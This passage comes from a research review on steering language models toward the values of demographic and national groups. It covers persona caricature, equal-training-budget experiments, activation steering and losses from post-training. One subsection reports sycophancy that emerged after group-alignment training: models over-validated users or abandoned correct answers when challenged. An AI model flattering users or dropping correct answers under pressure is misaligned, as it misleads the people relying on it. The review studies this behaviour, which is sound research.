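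Other evidence is mixed. In *CoMPosT*, the conservative persona was among the five most exaggerated in both settings and the liberal one was not, but that experiment used only GPT-4. Michailidis and colleagues found that full personas of both parties preferred their own side equally strongly. Republican personas became more reluctant than Democratic ones to follow opponents only after the researchers removed partisan lines. Models may well caricature the right more, but none of these studies has shown by how much.

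*CoMPosT* and the study by Wang and colleagues both find that models portray non-binary people in the United States poorly. Models can also portray members of a majority poorly. On the question about life in America, the persona of a White person resembled outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because White Americans seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it comes from other people.

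Few comparable tests cover non-Western nationalities. The most detailed, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), compares the spread of models' answers with that of real respondents in 12 countries. It divides the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers, so 1 means equal variety and 0 means that every simulated person gives the same answer. The most accurate of the 16 models was a version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, that Ziaei fine-tuned on other questions from the survey.

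| Country | Accuracy | Share of human spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 |

The model was more accurate for Nigeria than for the United States, but it portrayed Nigerians as having nearly the same opinion. Some loss of spread is reasonable, because a short description cannot explain all the differences between people, and the best guess for people with similar descriptions is the same. Ziaei estimates that ideal guesses would keep about 0.31 of the spread on average. The model keeps less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, and much more for the Western countries.

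Tulu 3's base model did not show this inequality. Its answers varied slightly too much for both Western and non-Western countries. The inequality appeared after the first round of post-training and grew after the survey fine-tuning. It is not inevitable, since small Qwen models showed little or none of it. The test also used only six questions. On one, whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the fine-tuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. Many developers would want an assistant to give that answer as its own, but it misreports opinion in Kenya, where the average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

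For prompts that named only the country, the country-level figures from Chae and colleagues give no sign that models exaggerate non-Western countries more than Western ones. On average, the four models exaggerated Argentina's distinctiveness most, by a factor of about five, and India's least, by about 2.4. Kenya and Germany were almost level at just under four. Six countries are too few to settle the matter.

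Models seem to write from an outsider's perspective more often for some cultures than for others. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models write scripts in which a reporter interviews local people in ten cultures. Another model judged that the reporter came across as an outsider in 5% to 21% of the scripts set in the United States, 19% to 51% of those set in India, and 73% to 94% of those set in Papua New Guinea. The prompts did not specify where the reporter came from, so the outsider perspective was a default rather than a failure to follow instructions.

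Evidence from people in the countries concerned is rarer still. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), a case study of Bangladesh, reports that human responses scored higher than models' imitations for every type of persona, including religious and political ones. Because the study covers only one country, it cannot show that models imitate Bangladeshis less well than other people. None of these studies repeats Wang and colleagues' design in a non-Western country by having group members and outsiders answer the same questions.

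### Adding caricature to the cost

A stereotype is often the easiest way to get a model near a target. If the stereotype lies close to the group's average, one line of prompt may be enough to produce it, and the steering effort looks low. In the invented example above, the flattening model matches the group's average exactly, while a better imitation might need many sample answers from the group. Measuring only the effort needed to match the average would then make the group look easy to represent, because a bad representation is enough to match it.

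One remedy is to add a condition to the definition:

steering cost = the smallest e for which D(M(e), T) ≤ ε and a ≤ spread of M(e) ÷ spread of T ≤ b

The lower limit a rules out flattening, and the upper limit b rules out answers that are too scattered. In Ziaei's results, the fine-tuned model reaches at least 50% accuracy in all 12 countries. If it must also keep at least half the human spread, the same training is not enough for Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

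Spread alone is a weak test, because random answers also vary. Ziaei sent 5% of the questions to a second, less accurate model, which raised Nigeria's figure from 0.13 to 0.36 on held-out questions. Some of that variety may be noise rather than real disagreement among Nigerians. A stricter test would check whether the right people disagree, for instance by comparing answers by age, religion and region within each country. Researchers could also require the differences between groups to stay close to those among real people, which would catch the exaggeration and flattening that Chae and colleagues found. To detect stereotyped reasons and outsider perspectives, they would need written answers and judges who include members of the group.

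These requirements work better as separate conditions than as penalties in a single score. With a single score, a model could erase a minority and make up for it by matching the majority slightly more closely.

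## What the same training budget buys for different groups

Directly measuring the effort needed to steer a model toward a group's values is laborious, because researchers have to repeat an experiment at many levels of effort until the model gets close enough. It is simpler to give every group the same amount of training and compare the gains. If the model starts equally far from two groups' values and ends up closer to the first group's, then the second group requires more effort to reach any level of closeness that the model reached only for the first.

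A one-line prompt also takes the same effort for every group, but it relies on what the model already associates with the group's name. Training examples supply the group's answers, so gaps in the model's knowledge affect the result less. Using the same training budget for each group is therefore the clearest test of whether steering takes more effort for some groups.

### Thirteen American groups

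In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate version of each model to answer like each of 13 groups of Americans, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. The target answers came from the Pew polls in OpinionQA. GPT-OSS 120B rewrote each poll question as a message to a chatbot and wrote replies arguing for each answer. In every preference pair, the chosen reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected one argued for a different answer.

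Each group had 30 pairs per training question. Democrats and Republicans each had 28,170 pairs on the same 939 questions, and women and men each had 13,500 pairs on the same 450. The budgets are therefore equal between the parties and between the genders, but the results for Democrats are not comparable with those for women.

The researchers then used about 265 new questions to check how often each model favoured its group's most common answer. The table shows the average for the four models before and after DPO.

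| Group | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| High school or less | 39.1% | 45.5% | 6.4 |
| Some college | 41.2% | 48.4% | 7.2 |
| College degree | 40.1% | 47.8% | 7.7 |
| Low income | 40.5% | 49.4% | 8.9 |
| Middle income | 40.6% | 47.4% | 6.8 |
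| High income | 39.8% | 46.2% | 6.4 |
| Married or living with a partner | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |
| Previously married | 40.0% | 46.4% | 6.4 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |

Training improved the match for every group, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened in all five categories. The gap between Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 points. After 28,170 training pairs, the models matched Republicans about as often as they had matched Democrats before training.

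The models' starting distance from each group does not explain this result. They started further from Republicans and had more room to improve, but improved only about half as much. A one-line persona in the same experiment, by contrast, helped Republicans more. The models' match with women started slightly worse than their match with men, improved about three times as much and ended up better.

To check whether the differences depended on the choice of test questions, Zhao and colleagues resampled the questions 1,000 times. Three differences in gain had 95% intervals that excluded zero:

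- Democrats gained 6.1 points more than Republicans (interval 1.3 to 11.4).
- Women gained 6.3 points more than men (2.5 to 9.9).
- People who had never married gained 3.6 points more than those who were married or living with a partner (0.1 to 6.7).

The first two differences appeared in all four models and the third in three. No difference by education or income was statistically clear. The marital result is the weakest of the three, because its interval almost includes zero and it is one of 11 comparisons. For gender, the evidence that women gained more than men is stronger than the evidence that the gap between them widened. Women started 1.8 points behind, so if they gained only 2.5 points more than men, the low end of the interval, they would have finished 0.7 points ahead, a smaller gap than before. The researchers trained each version only once, so the intervals do not show how much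 the results would vary across repeated training runs.

The choice of training method affects the inequality too. With supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies from the same pairs, Democrats gained 5.5 points and Republicans 4.3, so the gap between them grew only slightly. Women still gained far more than men (8.7 points against 0.8). DPO produced a larger average gain than supervised fine-tuning (7.3 points against 4.9), but it also widened the gap between the parties more.

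Zhao and colleagues did not test what caused the unequal gains. They suggest that earlier post-training may have pushed the models to the left, which would make Republican answers harder to learn, or that preference training moves models more easily toward some opinions than others. The groups may also differ in how much their members disagree. If 51% of one group and 90% of another choose an answer, both groups get 30 pairs in its favour, but the first group's majority answer may be harder to predict on new questions.

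The experiment shows that equal training had unequal effects, but without a control it does not show why. One way to investigate would be to divide respondents into groups at random and train a model on each, since any inequality between these groups could not come from a demographic difference. The researchers caution that an unequal gain is not in itself unfair.

### Changes in sycophancy

Training on a group's opinions also affected sycophancy, which the training was not meant to change. Zhao and colleagues gave the models about 2,000 factual questions and 200 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The prompts for the trained models did not name a demographic group. Another model rated how strongly the replies to the posts validated the poster, how far they accepted the poster's account and how much they hedged. The factual questions tested whether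 a model followed a user's mistaken belief or abandoned a correct answer when challenged.

Three of the seven measures varied between target groups by more than chance: validation and two measures of how the model responded to a challenge. After DPO, models trained on Democrats' answers validated authors more than before, while those trained on Republicans' answers validated them less. The difference between them averaged 0.27 on a five-point scale. The decrease appeared in all four Republican-trained models, but the increase appeared in only three of the Democrat-trained ones.

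When the user challenged answers to questions unrelated to politics, the Democrat-trained models changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 10% of the questions, and the Republican-trained models did so on 13%. The same training budget therefore gave Republicans a smaller gain in opinion match and a model that was somewhat more likely to abandon correct answers.

The difference in validation may reflect opinions more than flattery. In one post, a man had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. A model trained on Democrats' answers reassured him, while one trained on Republicans' answers defended workplace rules. The most similar training question was whether people had reduced their hours to balance work and family. Democrats most often said yes and Republicans no. The models may have applied these answers to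 the man's situation, but similarity alone does not prove that this question influenced their replies.

A single sycophancy score would hide many of these changes because they go in opposite directions. In 9 of the 52 models trained with DPO, a combined score would have barely changed even though at least one measure shifted by more than a standard deviation.

### Five countries with nearly equal data

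The closest international equivalent comes from *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of about 500,000 preference examples from 20 countries. It draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 92 countries. The researchers selected 100 respondents from each country to match that country's mix of sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's survey answers into requests for advice, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred reply advises against it.

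The researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The training budgets were almost equal, ranging from 17,400 examples for Japan to 18,884 for Malaysia. The researchers tested the models on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies that scores cultures on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. GPT-5 Mini scored the replies from 1 to 7, and the error is the average distance between those scores and the country's own GLOBE scores.

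Training reduced the error for every country, by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. For India, the researchers also tested a smaller budget and a different source of data:

| Training data for India | Examples | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.304 | |
| Invented Indian personas | 5,000 | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| Survey respondents | 5,000 | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| Survey respondents | 18,096 | 0.943 | 27.7% |

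The first 5,000 survey-based examples reduced India's error by a larger percentage than all 17,400 examples did for Japan. By this measure, steering toward Japan's values took much more effort. In the table, survey-based examples also reduced error more than twice as much as the same number of examples based on invented personas, so equal numbers of examples are a fair budget only if their quality is similar.

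However, much of the improvement was not specific to the country. The average distance between two countries' real profiles was 0.494, but between two DPO-trained models it was only 0.089, so DPO kept about 18% of the real variation between countries. Supervised fine-tuning kept 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

The trained models were so similar that one country's model would probably have worked fairly well for another. Switching models can change a country's error by at most the distance between the two models. If India's model was about as far from the others as the average pair, a model trained on Brazilian or Japanese answers would have kept at least three quarters of India's 0.361 improvement. The unequal gains may therefore depend largely on which countries happened to lie in the direction that all five models moved.

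Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that their training taught the models about particular groups. On questions where two groups had different most common answers, the DPO models chose the most common answer of the group they were trained on 41% of the time. Models trained on the other group chose that answer 28% of the time, slightly less than the 29% before training.

Prompts did little in the PLURAL experiment. Telling the model the user's country reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these reductions was statistically significant. Even giving the model the country's nine GLOBE scores often failed to improve on the default. But the prompts only described the user and did not ask the model to answer as someone from that country. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, describing the user was the least effective way of naming a country. The model was also small. Prompts might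 work better with clearer instructions or a stronger model.

People in three of the countries also judged the models, choosing the trained model's reply as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result for Brazil was not statistically significant. Japan had the smallest reduction in error but did almost as well as India in these judgments, so which country benefits most from a given budget depends partly on how researchers measure the benefit.

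### Whether small budgets narrow the gaps

If a few dozen examples were enough for any group, the unequal effort of steering would matter less in practice. In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) steered two models with only 50 annotated examples per perspective. They used activation steering, with vectors based on how written feedback from each perspective changed the model's internal features.

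On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon distance from human answers fell from 0.345 to 0.291 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.414 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B. Using up to 150 examples brought no further improvement. Supplying feedback with every question reduced the distances more, to 0.245 and 0.239.

These are averages across countries, so they cannot show whether the gaps between countries narrowed. Some results suggest that the effort was unequal. In Gemma, the best layer for the intervention differed between perspectives, and two of the last layers tested worked worst for the vectors based on Asian culture and right-wing Reddit users. Using one layer for everyone could put some groups at a disadvantage, but finding the best layer for each would take extra work that the count of 50 examples leaves out. The method also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and Luo and colleagues note that training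 one from scratch arguably takes more resources than efficient fine-tuning.

In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data from an experiment in which 929 Americans played attackers choosing between two defended targets. Training on as few as about 30 people's responses at least halved the model's distance from human answers for every ethnic group. But the model's answers remained closest to those of White participants, even when the training sample included the groups as equally as possible. The task concerned beliefs about security rather than moral or political values. Small groups also have noisier answer distributions, which can make a model look further from them than it is.

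A small budget can also leave some people worse off. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning used only 20 respondents per country and raised average alignment in every model. But for one Nigerian persona, alignment fell in every model family, including from 51.52 to 37.59 in Qwen. The average gain hid this loss, though one persona is not enough to conclude that Nigerians lost out overall.

Larger datasets give conflicting results. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that survey-based training brought especially large gains for rural residents, people aged 76 and over and people on low incomes, which reduced their disadvantage. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained each model on 70,000 combined sets of answers from many American groups. This reduced the distance from human answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives, and the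 improvements were consistent across groups of different sizes.

In contrast, Ziaei's survey training of Tulu 3 widened the gap between Western and other countries. The share of the spread in human answers that the model kept fell from 0.86 to 0.76 for Western countries and from 0.49 to 0.33 for the others.

The training objective may account for some of this disagreement. Suh and colleagues trained models to reproduce the full distribution of a group's answers, penalizing them for giving common answers too little probability. Zhao and colleagues used only the most common answer. But including the full distribution in the training signal is not enough to preserve the spread of answers. Ziaei also rewarded a small Qwen model for each answer in proportion to how many people gave it. The model could get the most reward by always choosing the most popular answer, and the spread it kept fell from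 0.73 to 0.21.

Small training budgets can improve a model's average match, but there is no good evidence that they reliably narrow the gaps between groups. To settle the question, researchers would have to train the same model on the same groups with several budget sizes, which Agarwal and colleagues did only for India.

### Who pays for the data

Equal training budgets are possible only where someone has already collected survey answers. For PLURAL, national survey teams and their funders bore the main cost, usually interviewing at least 1,200 people per country face to face. Once those interviews exist, adding respondents to the training set mainly takes computing time, but for a country outside the survey, someone has to conduct the interviews first.

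Existing datasets of human preferences include very few people from some countries. According to Agarwal and colleagues, PRISM, a preference dataset with participants from 75 countries, has nine people from India, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. Over 40% of its participants come from the United States or the United Kingdom. Agarwal and colleagues also could not find enough people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe on Prolific, an online recruitment platform, to judge their models. Checking whether training worked for these two countries would therefore require recruiting people another way.

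Groups within a country can be missing too. A sample of 100 Indians chosen by sex, age and education would include very few people from Assam, if any. In the American experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a question for a group only if more than 30 of its members had answered it. They also excluded people with no party leaning from the party data and people outside the survey's two gender categories from the gender data, so they trained no model to answer like either of these groups.

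Developers can generate the missing data with another language model, as Luo and colleagues did for GlobalOpinionQA. This is cheap, but the model may already misrepresent the group. Alternatively, local developers, public funders or members of the group can pay for interviews and annotation, or contribute their own time. Well-documented groups can skip much of that work, so counting only training examples understates how much more money and time steering takes for less documented groups.

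## Why some targets are harder to reach

The same effort can bring a model closer to one target than another, even when it starts equally far from both. Apart from developers deliberately blocking some values, this has four likely causes. The model may lack knowledge about the group, or have it but not use it. It may link values that the group treats as separate. Or later training may have made it less able to move away from its default position.

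These causes have different remedies. A model that lacks knowledge of a culture needs new data, for example, while one that has the knowledge but doesn't use it may need only a better prompt. For each cause, the table gives a result that would point to it.

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model fails direct questions about the group in any language, and supplying the facts helps |
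| Unused knowledge | The model answers direct questions correctly but ignores those answers until the prompt gives a stronger cue |
| Linked values | The model can reach each value separately but not the combination |
| Lost flexibility | An earlier version of the same model reaches the target with the same prompt, and the later version does not |

A target can be hard to reach for several of these reasons at once, and most experiments test only one.

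### Missing knowledge

When a model gives a wrong answer about a culture in the local language, it may not know the culture or may not handle the language well. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates the two by posing each question in both English and the local language. It counts knowledge as completely missing only when a set of 23 models does no better than chance in either language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) adds a correction for language ability. Suppose a model scores 10 points lower in the local language than in English on questions about the local culture, but 15 points lower on questions that need no local knowledge. Weaker language skills alone would lower both scores by 15 points, so using the local language made the cultural knowledge about 5 points easier to reach. The paper's method uses estimates of ability instead of raw scores, because one set of questions may be harder than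 the other.

For some cultures, the main problem is probably missing knowledge rather than the language of the prompt. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. In six of them, the accuracy and richness of the cultural content did not differ significantly between English and Igbo prompts. The content was already weak in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made the writing less fluent. However, the models may have known more than either prompt brought out.

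*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) took vague questions about images from Korea and rewrote them to be explicit. The share of errors due to missing cultural knowledge rose from 12.7% to 19.0%, because clearer wording removed other kinds of error. In one case of missing knowledge, models mistook orange bags beside a rural road for safety markers or wasp traps, while Korean drivers would recognise them as sandbags for snow. Faulty general reasoning still caused about 80% of the errors.

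These tests cover facts, and a model that does not recognise a sandbag may still predict Korean opinion on divorce. Dang and colleagues tested values more directly by giving Qwen a detailed Indian persona. The prompt included the typical Indian survey answers, but Qwen's answers still fell well short of matching India's. Missing knowledge is a problem for cultural facts, but there is little evidence that it is the main reason steering fails on values.

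### Unused knowledge

GPT-4o showed unused knowledge when it answered a question about Japanese pumpkins correctly only when the question mentioned Japan. To measure how common this is, Veselovsky and colleagues gave seven models questions with two options, one American and one local, such as whether George or Sergey is a likely name. They asked each question in the local language without naming a country, and again in English with a line such as "I live in Russia." The explicit–implicit gap is the difference between the two versions in how often the model chose the local option.

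The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points for Aya 8B, a multilingual model, in Bengali. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps. Gemma 2 averaged 35 points with 9 billion parameters and 22 points with 27 billion. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, often closed much of the gap. For Llama 3.1 8B in Russian, the gap fell from 47 to 13 points. The models clearly contained knowledge that the original prompts did not draw out, though some of it was basic, such as choosing the name Sergey over George.

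It is less clear that unused knowledge makes some countries harder to reach than others. Averaged over the seven models, the gap was 35 points for Bangladesh, 30 for France and the United States, 24 for Turkey and 22 for Russia. The American figure compares English prompts with and without a line saying that the user lives in the United States. Naming the country therefore made answers more fitting even for Americans, and helped them more than it helped Russians.

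Naming the country also made the models' writing more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories and measured how similar the versions were. Similarity rose in every model tested, although for GPT-4o the increase was within the margin of error. A language model rated the stories as more stereotypical when the prompt named the country.

Activation steering avoided much of this. When a steering vector replaced the country's name, Gemma 2 9B's stories had an average similarity of 0.338, compared with 0.331 with no cue and 0.372 with the country named. The judge rated the steered stories as less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture than those from prompts that named the country, but no one from the cultures concerned rated them.

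But steering recovered only part of the unused knowledge. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local option. The vector in the middle column came only from questions about personal names.

| Country | Language only | With steering vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 63% | 74% | 89% |
| France | 55% | 66% | 88% |
| Russia | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| Turkey | 56% | 78% | 92% |
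| United States | 52% | 72% | 88% |

Naming the country worked about equally well everywhere, but the vector closed 78% of the gap between the first and last columns for Russia and only 34% for France. A target that is easy to reach with one method may therefore be hard to reach with another. Steering also lowered the model's score by 2 to 4 points on a test of general knowledge and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

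Models can also fail to use what they know in longer answers. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied nine peoples, including the Hmong, who live on both sides of China's south-western border. They asked models yes-or-no questions about cross-border ties and separately asked for open descriptions. They scored the descriptions from 4 to 12, giving low scores to those that presented a people only as a minority within one country. The average score differed by only 0.15 points depending on whether the model had answered the matching factual question correctly. Models can guess yes-or-no answers, so the test probably overstates what they knew. The open prompts did not ask for a cross-border view, so the result is evidence about the models' defaults rather than about failed steering.

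### Where steering also needs the country's name

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* tests whether a model's internal features contain cultural knowledge that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The researchers ran 4,334 short statements about 22 countries through open models and recorded how strongly each feature responded. They kept the features that best revealed which country a statement was about. One of these responded to olives and olive oil and was shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. A country's "cultural embedding" is the average response of these features to the statements about it. To steer toward Thailand, they subtracted the average embedding of the other 21 countries from Thailand's, converted the result into a direction in the model's activations and added it while the model wrote.

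Two language models compared stories that Gemma 2 9B wrote with steering alone to stories it wrote when the prompt said "I am from" followed by the country. They judged the steered story more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. The steered story also contained rarer cultural details in 53% of comparisons and more common ones in 17%. Gemma therefore had knowledge that this prompt did not bring out. A stronger prompt might have brought out more, because stating the user's country is one of the weakest ways to request a cultural perspective.

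The table shows how steered stories did against stories from the prompt alone in 25 comparisons per country, first using only steering and then adding steering to the prompt.

| Country | Steering alone: wins, ties, losses | Steering and country named: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 5, 9, 11 | 13, 7, 5 |
| Israel | 5, 10, 10 | 9, 10, 6 |
| Russia | 10, 5, 10 | 11, 6, 8 |

By contrast, Thailand had 19 wins and 3 losses with steering alone. The paper suggests that for Egypt, Israel and Russia, the steering direction contains relevant knowledge but does not identify the country clearly enough on its own. It does not explain why this would be true of these three.

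Some of the pattern could be due to chance. If steering alone and the prompt worked equally well for Egypt, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 11 would still occur about 21% of the time, so a few such results are likely among 22 countries. The change for Russia is also very small. The strongest evidence is Egypt's improvement when the prompt named the country, but it needs a larger test.

The choice of countries also limits what the results can explain. The researchers included only countries with at least 500 statements in their source dataset, and none of those countries is in sub-Saharan Africa. The method is therefore untested on Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria, which are at the bottom of DiSCo's ranking and where missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation.

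### Values that move together

A model may also know a group's values but be unable to adopt one of them without also adopting another. To test this, Dang and colleagues wrote 600 two-option dilemmas with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days off that employees choose. They used half of the dilemmas to build steering vectors and the other half to test three small models, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets.

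They followed each dilemma with the option for one end of an axis of the cultural map, such as secular values, and then with the option for the other end. They recorded the model's activations each time and averaged the differences:

v = average of (activations with the secular option − activations with the traditional option)

They then added a multiple of this vector, which contains no information about any country, to the activations at four layers.

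The entanglement ratio measures how much the model moves along the other axis:

E = movement along the other axis ÷ movement along the intended axis

A ratio of 0 means the model moved only as intended, and a ratio of 1 means it moved equally far along both axes.

| Model | Vector alone | Vector and detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

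Adding a prompt noticeably reduced the ratio only for Llama, where it fell most on legal dilemmas, from 0.52 to 0.36. Even with the prompt, the ratio on workplace dilemmas was at least 0.80 in all three models. Some of the link may come from the dilemmas themselves, because a dispute at work can involve both religion and self-expression. When 65 Vietnamese people answered the survey questions and a sample of the dilemmas, their survey answers predicted their choices for only six of the ten topics.

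The link is partly accurate, because real countries show it too. Across countries, the two axes have a correlation of 0.47 and equal spread, so a country one unit further along one axis is on average 0.47 units further along the other. The ratios for the vectors alone are all above 0.7, so the models seem to link the values more tightly than countries do. However, the ratio ignores direction, so it does not show whether the extra movement went the same way as in the human data. The correlation is also between country averages, so it does not show that the same values go together among individuals within a country, and it can't justify the link when the target is one person or a subgroup.

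The link between the two axes therefore causes more error for some targets than for others. Suppose steering moves a model 2 units toward self-expression and, with a ratio of 0.77, about 1.5 units toward secular values. If the target is 2 units higher than the model's starting point on self-expression and 1 unit higher on secular values, the model overshoots on secular values by about half a unit. If the target is instead 1 unit lower on secular values, the model ends about 2.5 units too high. Many Latin American countries combine fairly traditional values with self-expression, and many formerly communist countries combine secular values with a focus on survival. The link should make such targets harder to reach than countries that follow the usual pattern, but four target countries are too few to test this.

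Linked values do not explain every failure in the experiment. Denmark is high on both axes, so the link should have helped. But a vector and a detailed prompt closed only 24% of Gemma's distance from Denmark, compared with 80% of its distance from India. The same method closed 77% of Qwen's distance from Denmark, so the difficulty lay in how Gemma responded rather than in something about Danish values that would affect every model.

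The steering method can also determine whether side effects resemble human patterns. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as concern for friends and concern for all people, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as independence and conformity, tend to conflict. Similarities between vectors built by averaging differences in activations partly matched the circle, with a correlation of up to 0.51. Steering toward one value with these vectors tended to strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites. Vectors optimised to produce a desired answer changed the intended value about as well, but they did not significantly match the circle and affected other values less predictably.

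Steering behaviours other than cultural values also commonly causes side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours, steering one significantly changed the other.

When models are steered with prompts, separate errors on each value can produce a low success rate for combinations, even if the values are not linked. In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) had three recent commercial models answer questions about migration as six kinds of Nepali commenter. Native speakers found that the models expressed each of four requested traits 59% to 77% of the time, but all four only 33% of the time. If the errors were unrelated, multiplying the four success rates would predict about 24%, so the models did slightly better on combinations than their separate errors imply.

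In the same experiment, models expressed the requested value orientation almost equally often for collectivist personas (70.4%) and more Western, individualist ones (68.5%), although the sample was too small to rule out a gap of less than about 20 points. Political combinations that models rarely reach, such as economically left-wing but socially traditional, are stronger evidence of linked values in prompts.

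### Flexibility lost in later training

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found in *Spectrum Tuning* that post-training can reduce a model's in-context steerability, which is its ability to adapt to examples that conflict with what it would otherwise predict. This happens even though post-training teaches models to follow instructions, which should make them easier to steer. The researchers compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions released by the same developers. In one test, the prompt contained some of a person's World Values Survey answers and the model had to predict the next one.

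Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. On ability tests with a single correct answer, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 and fell in 2, so the loss did not come from a general inability to learn from examples.

To restore this flexibility, Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including predicting individual people's opinions. They trained base models on some of these tasks and kept the rest for testing. Each training sequence contained several answers from the same person or source, so the model had to adjust its predictions as it read. The table shows results on some of the test tasks. The last three rows give the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers on GlobalOpinionQA. This divergence is the square of the distance used earlier, and lower values are better.

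| | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey accuracy, Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Survey accuracy, Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Survey accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Divergence, Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Divergence, Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Divergence, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Instruction tuning lowered accuracy by at most about two points, but it greatly increased the divergence for Gemma and Qwen. Sorensen and colleagues attribute much of this increase to models putting too much probability on one answer. Instruction tuning therefore harmed the models' ability to represent a divided population more than their ability to predict an individual's answers. Spectrum tuning reversed most of this harm, but the resulting models were generally less capable than instruction-tuned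 ones.

The comparison shows that post-training caused the loss, but not which part of it did. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models expectations too strong for examples to override, or may train them too heavily on tasks with one correct answer, but they did not test either explanation. They also did not compare countries, so their results cannot show whether some groups lose more than others.

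In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model toward one set of values makes the opposite values harder to reach. They used everyday dilemmas about six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each side, then instructed the copies to answer from either side.

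In theory, even a small reward for one side can change a model's default greatly. If every answer on the favoured side earns the same extra reward, then fully optimised training gives

new odds of the favoured side = old odds × e^(k × extra reward)

where k sets how hard training pushes the model away from its starting point. If the two sides start out equally likely and k × extra reward is 3, the odds become about 20 to 1, so the other side appears in only about 5% of answers. A model could in principle still give the other side's answer on request.

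In the experiments, the models started out easy to steer in both directions, but as training continued they increasingly chose the favoured answer even when told to follow the opposite principle. This also happened on work and family dilemmas, which the researchers had left out of training. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback all had this effect. The effect makes one target harder to reach than its opposite, unlike a general loss of flexibility.

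Dierking and colleagues then tested whether steering failed because the models could not identify the requested answer or because they identified it but did not give it. They showed a model a dilemma and a principle and asked which option matched the principle. On most questions where steering failed, the model failed this recognition test too. Training Llama further on recognition questions alone raised both its recognition and its steerability from near zero to over 90%, while the model largely kept its new default.

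This does not prove that lost recognition caused the steering failures. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so training on one could have helped directly with the other. The models probably had not forgotten the opposite values. Some versions that no longer chose the opposite option could still argue for it in their own words, and a small amount of training made them choose it again. The models may therefore have lost flexibility because they learned to ignore the instruction that should make them use what they know.

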